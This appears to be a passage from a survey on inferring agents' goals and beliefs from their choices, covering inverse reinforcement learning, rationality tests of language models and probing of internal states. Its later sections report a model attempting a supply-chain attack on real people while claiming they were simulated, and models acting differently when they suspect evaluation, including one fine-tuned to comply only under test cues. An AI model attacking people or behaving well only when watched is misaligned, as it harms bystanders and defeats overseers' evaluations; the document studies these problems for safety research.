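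If the assumption is false, her behaviour may not reveal it. Suppose she wrongly believes that a good car always wears out within a year, when the chance is really one-half. With β = 0.9 and σ = 1, she replaces a worn car 37% of the time and a good one 7% of the time. The observer knows that her reward for replacing a car is −1. If he assumes that she also knows the real odds, his model will fit her behaviour perfectly, but he will infer that a year in a good car is worth 2.3 to her when it is actually worth 3. He will have mistaken her pessimism about how long cars last for a weaker taste for good ones.

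### What tennis players believe

Experts who have made the same decision thousands of times plausibly have rational expectations. Professional tennis is a good place to check this, because the goal is hardly in doubt. In a service game, one player serves until someone has won at least four points and leads by at least two, so we can give the server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Since we know the reward, we can use the server's choices to infer beliefs instead of goals.

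Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, 2025) studied whether servers aimed to the receiver's left, right or body. If a server mixes these directions in equilibrium, each must give the same chance of winning, since otherwise the server would gain by using the better one more often. Earlier studies had mostly found equal chances. Anderson and colleagues rejected equality for most of the elite players they analysed. They think their result differs from earlier ones mainly because they took account of where the previous serves had gone.

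They calculated that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing better directions, provided that Djokovic didn't adapt. Gains this large are possible because small advantages accumulate over a game. A server who wins 55% of points wins 62% of games.

Anderson and colleagues then asked what servers would have to believe for their actual choices to make sense. The answer depends on how far ahead they plan:

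| What the server tries to win | How well this explains the serves |
|---|---|
| The current serve only | Usually rejected, because players aim first and second serves differently |
| The current point | Best in most cases |
| The whole service game | Nearly always rejected, because the implied beliefs are too pessimistic |

Players who try to win the current point respond almost optimally to the beliefs this model assigns them. Anderson and colleagues conclude that these players lose games mainly because they misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths, and much less because they plan poorly.

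This is good evidence against rational expectations, but knowing the reward was not enough to determine the servers' beliefs. The same serves imply different beliefs under different assumptions about planning. Rejecting the whole-game model because the beliefs it implies are too pessimistic also assumes that players aren't that badly wrong. Rawat and Rust add that the method needs reasonable restrictions on the form of the beliefs. Anderson and colleagues described each server's beliefs with 32 parameters, although the game has 324 combinations of score and recent serves.

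### Comparing choices with the truth

Sometimes the observer can find out later what the true state was. Suppose a doctor examines patients and decides whether to treat them. The observer doesn't know what she noticed or what she concluded from it, but later tests show who was ill. For each of two illnesses, half the patients she examines have it:

| | Ill patients she treats | Healthy patients she treats |
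|---|---|---|
| Minor illness | 80% | 20% |
| Serious illness | 60% | 40% |

Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin proposed a condition for data like these, called no improving action switches. It requires that she could not have done better by replacing one action with another every time she took it. Let b be how much better she thinks it is to treat an ill patient than to leave him untreated, and c how much worse she thinks it is to treat a healthy patient than to leave him untreated. For the minor illness, she must not gain by withholding every treatment she gave, so 0.8b ≥ 0.2c. She must also not gain by treating everyone she left untreated, so 0.2b ≤ 0.8c. Together, these mean that b is between c/4 and 4c.

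For the serious illness, b must be between two-thirds of c and one and a half times c. The range is narrower because she makes more mistakes. When she treats someone for the serious illness, there is a 40% chance that he is healthy, and she would take that risk only if b was at least two-thirds of c. No positive values of b and c would meet the condition if she treated 20% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones, because b would have to be both at least four times c and at most a quarter of c.

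These ranges assume that she knows half the patients are ill. If she thinks only a quarter are, both limits on b/c triple. The observer has inferred what she learned from her examinations without seeing them, but he still needs to know what she believed beforehand.

The other condition concerns how she divides her attention. Suppose the observer knows that a right decision is worth 1 to her for the minor illness and 10 for the serious one, and a wrong decision is worth nothing. Accuracy takes effort, and the observer doesn't know how much. She is right 80% of the time about the minor illness and 60% of the time about the serious one, so from one patient of each kind she expects

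0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8.

If she swapped her levels of attention, she would expect a total of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.6 for the same effort overall. Caplin and Mark Dean's condition, no improving attention cycles, rules this out by requiring that no such swap, or longer cycle of swaps, would raise the expected total. They proved that choices satisfy both conditions if and only if some cost of attention explains them.

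Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) showed how the attention condition relates to GARP. Let k be the utility the doctor loses through the extra effort of being right 80% of the time instead of 60%. She makes that effort for the minor illness, where it gains her 0.2, so k is at most 0.2. She doesn't make it for the serious illness, where it would gain her 2, so k is at least 2. No k satisfies both. These are Afriat's inequalities with the unknown k in place of the unknown utility, and with every multiplier λ equal to 1. GARP is a weaker test because it lets the multipliers differ between problems. Her choices would pass it, because she might weigh effort against results differently for each illness.

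Failing the stricter test therefore doesn't prove that she is careless about serious illness. The test assumes that the two illnesses are equally hard to diagnose, but the serious one may be harder.

*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2020) applies both conditions to agents that gather evidence one piece at a time, then stop and act, such as a search team deciding where to look next. The observer knows the true state and the final action, but not the evidence or when the agent stopped. With at least two agents that face different penalties for errors, the observer can test whether each does at least as well with its own strategy as it would with any of the others'. If they all pass, the observer gets a set of possible penalties. This test is weaker than a test of full optimality, since every agent might overlook a better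 strategy that none of them uses.

### Agents with unknown world models

For an AI system in a new environment, the observer may know the goal and still not know what the system expects its actions to do there. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much its past behaviour reveals. They assume that:

- the system acts as if it has a world model, meaning a causal account of how each variable affects the others, and takes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model;
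- the system is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched it;
- the observer can see the utility it gets.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned exactly how patients respond to each. Now it will treat people who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Which treatment will it choose?

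| | Healthy blood pressure, recovers | Healthy blood pressure, doesn't recover | Other blood pressure | Recovery rate it might expect with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40–100% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20–80% |

The drug changes nothing for patients who already had healthy blood pressure, so the AI must expect them to respond as before. It has never seen how the other 60% would respond with healthy blood pressure, so it might expect all of them to recover, or none. It could believe that A is up to 80 percentage points better than B or up to 40 points worse. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that both fit everything the observer has seen, but A is better in one and B is better in the other.

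When the observer has no other information about the patients, he can rule out B if the worst the AI could expect from A is better than the best it could expect from B:

P_A(recovers, healthy) > P_B(recovers, healthy) + 1 − P_B(healthy),

where "healthy" refers to blood pressure before the drug. If 90% of patients had healthy blood pressure and responded as in the table, the AI would expect A to work for at least 90% of them and B for at most 55%, so it would certainly choose A. With these response rates, the prediction is safe whenever more than two-thirds of patients already have healthy blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues prove that a condition of this form is exact: if it fails, some world model that fits the data would lead the AI to choose B.

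Watching the AI in several environments can narrow the ranges. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, no amount of data can rule out either treatment.

The bounds also weaken if the assumptions hold only roughly. If the AI's beliefs about the familiar environment can be wrong by up to 0.1 (in total variation distance), it might consider A up to 55 points worse than B instead of 40. If it pursues its own target, which is met at least 90% of the time when a patient recovers, the figure is 64 points. If its target might have nothing to do with recovery, the figure is 100 and the observer can't rule out anything. The observer therefore needs at least a rough idea of the AI's goal to predict from its behaviour what it will do somewhere new.

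Some beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour even in the familiar environment. Suppose we call a decision fair to a patient if it would have worked equally well had the patient belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues show that any behaviour is consistent with the AI believing all its decisions are fair in this sense.

### Reading a world model from a policy

If the observer can choose the agent's goals, he can learn much more about its model of the world. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the idea with an agent that chooses between two treatments and wants to cure the patient. A hidden condition decides which treatment works, and an experimenter sets the probability α that the patient has it. As α rises, the agent eventually switches treatments. If it switches at α = 0.4, then

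0.4 × (cure rate of the first) = 0.6 × (cure rate of the second),

so it must expect the first treatment to be one and a half times as effective when the condition suits it. But if the agent values a cure by the first treatment twice as much, the same switch means that it expects the first to be only three-quarters as effective. As with the bets on rain, the switch reveals only a product.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to agents in an MDP without a fixed reward. The observer gives the agent a goal, such as reaching a certain state or completing a list of steps in order, and sees what it does. They assume that for every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. They don't assume that the agent has consistent preferences or was trained in a particular way.

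Take the unreliable door between rooms A and B, which opens with probability p. In a simplified version of their method, the observer tells the agent to try the door 100 times. It must first press a red button if it is aiming for more than k openings, or a blue one if it is aiming for k or fewer. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier result. If p is 0.9, it will press red when k is small and switch to blue when k is about 90, so the switch reveals p. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of their estimate is at most

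√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a perfect agent and goals of 100 steps, that is about 0.04. An agent that succeeds 1% as often as the best possible agent on goals of 10,000 steps would reveal p just as precisely. But an agent that is competent only at goals for the next step may reveal nothing about p.

A test of the method used a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

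The theorem lets us recover how the environment actually works, because no agent could succeed at so many goals unless its policy reflected how the environment works. Savage's theorem does not require the agent to succeed at many goals. Richens and colleagues note that one might be able to fit a belief and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, which would not show that the agent had learned anything.

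Both the door test and the theorem take the agent's goals as given. This method infers the environment from a policy and known goals, whereas IRL infers a goal from a policy and a known environment. If the agent likes pressing red buttons for their own sake, it will keep pressing red when k is above 90, and the observer will overestimate how often the door opens. The observer could catch this mistake by checking how often the agent achieves its stated goals.

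The observer can no longer use that check if he wants to learn the agent's beliefs, true or false. Richens and colleagues show that their method recovers the agent's own world model if the agent pursues its stated goals nearly as well as possible according to that model. But an agent that trusts the door too much would also press red too often and fail. The observer couldn't distinguish this agent from one that knows the odds and likes red buttons.

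## What do choice tests reveal about the goals of language models?

Economists can give a language model far more choices than they can give a person, cheaply and in any wording they like. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to test GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that powered ChatGPT at the time, in this way. In each task the model divided 100 points between two goods, and a point might buy 3 units of one or 1 unit of the other. Depending on the task, the two goods were payoffs in two equally likely outcomes, money today and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes.

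A run consisted of 25 tasks with random prices, and Chen and colleagues did 100 runs for each pair of goods. Depending on the goods, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs satisfied GARP exactly, on budgets where 99.9% of random choosers would have violated it. They also gave the tasks to 347 people from a representative US sample. The table shows average scores on Afriat's efficiency index, including scores for two variations of the prompt:

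| | Risk | Time | Giving | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, standard prompt | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, standard prompt | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, reworded prices | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, list of options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

With the standard prompt, the model was more consistent than people. Chen and colleagues therefore went on to estimate its utility functions. For giving, it put a weight of 0.51 on its own payoff and 0.49 on the stranger's, while people put 0.74 on their own. It would be easy to conclude that the model was unusually generous. But it also gave nearly equal weights to today and next month, and to meat and tomatoes, and its utility had about the same curvature in all four domains. Roughly, it acted as if it were maximizing

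√a + √b,

whatever a and b were. Someone with this utility function divides her points in proportion to what a point buys. If a point buys 3 units of one good or 1 of the other, she spends 75 points on the first and 25 on the second. A model that did this arithmetic on every prompt, without regard to what the goods were, would satisfy GARP in all four domains. An observer could then fit a utility function perfectly and still not know whether the model cared about strangers.

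### The same budget in other words

For the third row of the table, Chen and colleagues changed only how the prompt expressed prices, giving the number of points a unit cost instead of the number of units a point bought. The model could buy exactly the same bundles as before, but its scores fell sharply. In the giving decisions, it even tended to take more of whichever payoff was more expensive. Its average score in those decisions was 0.698, not far above the 0.659 that Choi and colleagues' random choosers averaged, although the budgets were different.

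For the last row, the model picked from a list of eleven bundles on the budget line. The list may leave out the bundle a chooser likes best, so some loss of consistency is reasonable, but the change lowered people's scores less than the model's. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split" when the prices looked unfamiliar and "all or nothing" when it saw a list. They didn't test this explanation.

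Newer models are less affected by some of these changes. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and giving tasks with four models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged at least 0.994 in both tasks. Two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen2.5 (7B), averaged between 0.953 and 0.994. The two small models were less consistent when offered a list of options. They were also less consistent when all 25 decisions were in one prompt, but this did not change the consistency of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.

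A model can choose consistently within each format but still make different choices in different formats. Wang and colleagues also had the models play simple games about sharing, cooperation and risk. Switching from open answers to a list of options significantly changed all four models' choices in about half of these games.

Assigning the model a persona had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues told the models to act as a man or a woman, a young child or an elderly person, or a member of some profession. None of these personas significantly changed how consistent the models were on the budget tasks, but some, such as occupations, did change their choices in the games. A model can thus act as if it had one utility function as a mathematician and another as an artist. An observer who pooled the choices from both roles might find contradictions that don't appear in either role alone.

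Whether these differences count as contradictions depends on how the observer describes the options, as with Sen's last apple. If a bundle is the same option however the prompt expresses its price, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself. If each wording makes it a different option, the two sets of answers can't conflict, but then neither set helps to predict the other. An observer who wants to know what a model will do for its users has good reason to ignore differences of wording and order, because users don't intend them to matter. The case for ignoring personas is weaker, since someone who asks a model to play a reckless gambler presumably wants different choices.

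*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends roughly this division. An evaluator should give the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and test for consistency within that role. The evaluator should also word the same problem in several ways and count any contradictions against the model. Even the fixed role may affect the result. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "economist" and "biotechnology expert" made models substantially less consistent, whereas Wang and colleagues found no such effect.

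### What would a perfect score mean?

Andrews bases the proposal on representation theorems, which state that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective rationalizes it. Afriat's theorem is one example, and Bruno de Finetti proved another about probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 50% chance to no rain. Someone could sell it a bet that pays $1 if it rains for 60 cents, and a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't for 50 cents. The seller would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever the weather. De Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities is open to a sure loss of this kind if and only if no probability distribution fits it.

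These tests suit language models because an evaluator can generate as many problems as she likes without knowing the right answers. If a model's choices satisfy GARP, maximizing some increasing utility function would produce them, so no other test of the same choices could rule out that explanation. Andrews suggests penalizing models during training according to the size of their violations.

Every increasing utility function passes the test, so a perfect score isn't evidence for one over another. Andrews stresses that a fully coherent model could have terrible objectives. A pass also shows consistency only across the prompts tested, and Andrews points out that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and relatively few budgets. Consistent choices between meat and tomatoes don't establish that a model will make consistent choices about a user's savings, let alone what it will try to do with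 them.

Some researchers have gone on to ask which utility functions fit models' choices. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025, according to Andrews, that larger models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility and have increasingly coherent values, some of them unappealing. Ajayi and colleagues stress-tested models in 2026 and found a good deal of remaining incoherence, so the strength of the original finding is still disputed. Even if it holds up, a utility function fitted to a model's answers mainly predicts more answers of the same kind. Using it to predict what the model would do as an agent, with tools and a long task, assumes that the same function governs both its answers and its actions.

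It would also help to know whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can together explain a model's choices. Echenique and Saito published an exact test of this in 2015, for people who divide money between bets on different events. Andrews found no study that had applied this test to language models.

### Reading preferences from a single word

Experimenters have to guess how noise enters people's choices, but they know how it enters a language model's, because the model picks each token by softmax. The model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and these logits serve as the utilities in the formula. Buchanan and Foster used this to study the preferences of twelve models. They described two investments by their average return and standard deviation, labelled them A and B, and made the model answer with one letter. They read the logits directly for seven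 models and mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated choices for the other five.

All twelve models preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available. Their rankings were also nearly always transitive. They did much worse when Buchanan and Foster varied things that shouldn't matter. Here are four of the models, with 1 as a perfect score:

| | Prefers the clearly better investment | Ranks transitively | Treats identical investments alike | Ignores a clearly worse third option |
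|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

When A and B were the same investment, GPT-4o chose one of the two letters more than 99% of the time. This is harmless in itself, since the user gets the same investment either way. The last column is more worrying because it shows that adding an option C that was worse than both A and B changed the odds between them. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change. Under softmax, the odds between two options depend only on their own logits, but adding an option also changes the prompt, which changes those logits.

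Llama's high scores in the last two columns partly reflect its weak preferences. A model that chose by coin toss would score 1 in both, because its odds would always be even. Llama's logits responded to the investments about forty times less strongly than Gemma's, so irrelevant changes had a weaker preference to disturb.

The high transitivity scores also need careful interpretation, because Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to remove the effect of position. Suppose that being listed first adds 1 to an investment's logit, while being the better investment adds 0.5. The average correctly shows a preference of 0.5 for the better investment. But a user who asks only once and lists the better investment second will get the worse one 62% of the time. According to Buchanan and Foster, this kind of instability changes a model's choice only when the model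 is close to indifferent.

They then fitted a simple utility function,

V = μ − b(μ² + s²),

where μ is the average return in per cent, s the standard deviation and b measures dislike of risk. Every model disliked risk, but the estimates of b ranged from 0.003 to 0.011. Take a choice between an average return of 8% with a standard deviation of 20%, and 12% with 35%. The formula favours the safer investment if b is above 0.0044. Qwen 3 (8B) would therefore take the riskier one and Ministral 3 (8B) the safer one, so a user who delegated this decision without mentioning risk would get whichever attitude came with the model.

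Buchanan and Foster also changed the attitude by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two chosen values of b. The model's choices then matched those values closely. This is good evidence that b describes something real about how a model picks investments in this format, but Buchanan and Foster add that it may not describe how the model makes other kinds of decision.

The tests that required one-letter answers also gave the models no time to reason. According to Andrews, Tak and colleagues found in 2026 that models often violated the axioms of expected utility, but did so substantially less when they reasoned more before answering. Tests with one-letter answers may therefore underestimate how consistent a model is when it can reason first.

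### Putting a price on things

Some systems ask a language model to judge what a particular user wants, fit a utility function to its judgements and choose on the user's behalf. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether any utility function could fit such judgements. They gave six models a written description of someone's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The models had to state either the most the person would pay for an item or how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another.

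The answers to these questions should agree. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and the tickets cost $350 and $270. The first flight leaves her $50 better off and the second $30, so the second would have to cost $20 less to be equally good. If the model instead estimates that the second could cost $15 more and still be equally good, its two sets of answers imply different choices of flight.

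Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, to separate random variation from lasting disagreement. They allowed every item to have any value, but no set of values fitted all of any model's answers. The best fit had a typical error of 1.6–6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, which might not matter much in practice, but 19–45% for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly differed for 42–88% of the pairs of offers, and the recommendations were clearly opposite for 2–12%.

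This test is much stricter than GARP because it requires amounts of money to match as well as rankings. It also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user however much she spends, which may be false for someone on a tight budget. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, and people also name inconsistent prices when the framing changes. The answers were also about what someone else wants, and a model with stable goals of its own could still be bad at this task. The results are therefore better evidence against building a shopping assistant this way than against the idea that models have goals.

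### Answers and actions

Asking a model about its goals is simpler than inferring them from its choices, but its answers may not match its behaviour. Andrews describes work by Yamin and colleagues, who asked models for probabilities in decision tasks and then examined their decisions. The stated probabilities would have fully explained the decisions if the models had acted on them, but they did not.

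A more serious mismatch appeared after a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services that others rely on) against real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations to find out why (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

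The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. If it believed this, the attack might show only a factual mistake, as Romeo's suicide did, and no indifference to people's safety. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A false belief can't explain those attacks if the model acted on the belief it stated.

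It may not have done, since a model could answer one way when a question draws its attention to the victims and reason another way during a task. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model has reasoned that its surroundings are simulated, because its stated justification may not accurately explain why it acted.

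### When a model suspects a test

A shopper who knows that an economist is watching may buy more vegetables than usual. Language models can also pick up signs that someone is testing them, and Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, works out what this implies for evaluators. The argument has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the model in a limited set of situations.
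2. The model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is in a test.
3. At least two hypotheses about its goals predict the same behaviour in every test situation and different behaviour elsewhere.

No test of this kind can tell the two hypotheses apart, even if it is repeated, because each possible test record has the same probability under one hypothesis as under the other.

The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The second makes the third more plausible, because a model that can't recognise tests must behave the same way when a test situation comes up in real use. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with robots that have to get past lava. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but in real use they are missing half the time. One robot avoids lava everywhere, one relies on the guardrails to find its way, and one takes a dangerous shortcut whenever guardrails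 are scarce. All three can pass every test, although the second lacks skill and the third prefers speed to safety. An evaluator could expose both by removing the guardrails, but she would have to know that the robots' behaviour depended on them.

Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to show that a model can work like this. It complied perfectly when the prompt contained an explicit sign of evaluation and behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. So ordinary training can produce such a model, but we can't tell from this how common such models are.

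Santos-Grueiro also gives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Let I be the mutual information, in natural units, between what the model sees and whether it is in a test, with tests and real tasks equally likely. Then the probability of any behaviour can differ between the two by at most

√(2I).

If the only sign is a phrase that appears in 55% of tests and 45% of real tasks, I is about 0.005 and the difference can't exceed 10 percentage points. If the phrase appears in 95% of tests and 5% of real tasks, the limit is above 99 points, which rules out almost nothing. An evaluator can therefore get more trustworthy results by making tests resemble real tasks, even if she knows nothing about the model's goals.

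An evaluator can also try to detect when a model suspects it is being tested. The model may say so in its reasoning, or the suspicion may show only in its internal states. Detection may be getting harder, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily behave better, and it can't necessarily tell tests from real use, because it may be just as suspicious in both. The evaluator needs to know how often the model is suspicious in each setting, and how it behaves differently when it is.

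Anthropic has looked for signs of this inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examines records of its tests. A second model then scores how much awareness of being tested shaped the tested model's behaviour. In 43% of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos 5, the score was high enough to indicate that this awareness had influenced a concrete choice. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 36%. The post criticises Anthropic for not saying how the choices changed, or by how much.

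A model's belief that it is being tested could bias the results in either direction. A model that expects a grade may behave better than usual, which makes it look too safe. A model may also behave worse because it thinks nothing is real, as when Mythos 5 reasoned that its victims were simulated and attacked them. An evaluator who doesn't know which effect is larger can't correct for them.

### Looking inside for a goal

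Arghal and colleagues studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a small grid and told it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. Every move was optimal in open grids, but only two-thirds were in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference, which suggests that the model responded to the layout of the task rather than to incidental features of the map.

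Arghal and colleagues also tested for other goals. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model always fetched the key first. It would do this if its only aim were to reach the goal, but also if it had a preference for keys. Removing the door separates the two explanations, much as jamming the door did for the agent in two rooms. With no door to open, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key about two-thirds of the time. They suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

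A wrong move might mean that the model wasn't trying to reach the goal, or that it was wrong about where things were. To look for internal evidence of which was true, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small neural network that reads information from a model's internal activity. The probe could reconstruct a rough map, which usually placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions but was vague about walls.

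On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Tests of behaviour alone could not have distinguished these explanations, because both predict wrong moves.

Some of these matches must be due to chance. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so even a map with the goal in a random place would make many wrong moves look right. The reconstructed map also predicted the model's behaviour slightly worse overall, with 82.5% of all moves right, compared with about 87% on the true map. Allowing for several possible positions of the model and the goal raised the reconstructed map's figure above the true map's, but a looser standard like this always counts more moves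 as right.

A second probe found traces of plans. Before the model began to reason, this probe predicted all five of the model's next moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. After the model had reasoned, the map was harder to recover, but accuracy in predicting just the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by altering its internal activity. This worked only when they altered every layer at once, and only at the points where the model read the grid or was about to answer. Altering single layers at the points where the probe had read the map had no effect. The evidence that the model used that map to choose its moves is therefore weak.

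The researchers also knew what to look for, because they had given the model its goal and could train the probe on thousands of grids with the goal square marked. An observer who doesn't know a model's goal has no such labels, and would have to guess the goal before deciding what the probe should detect.
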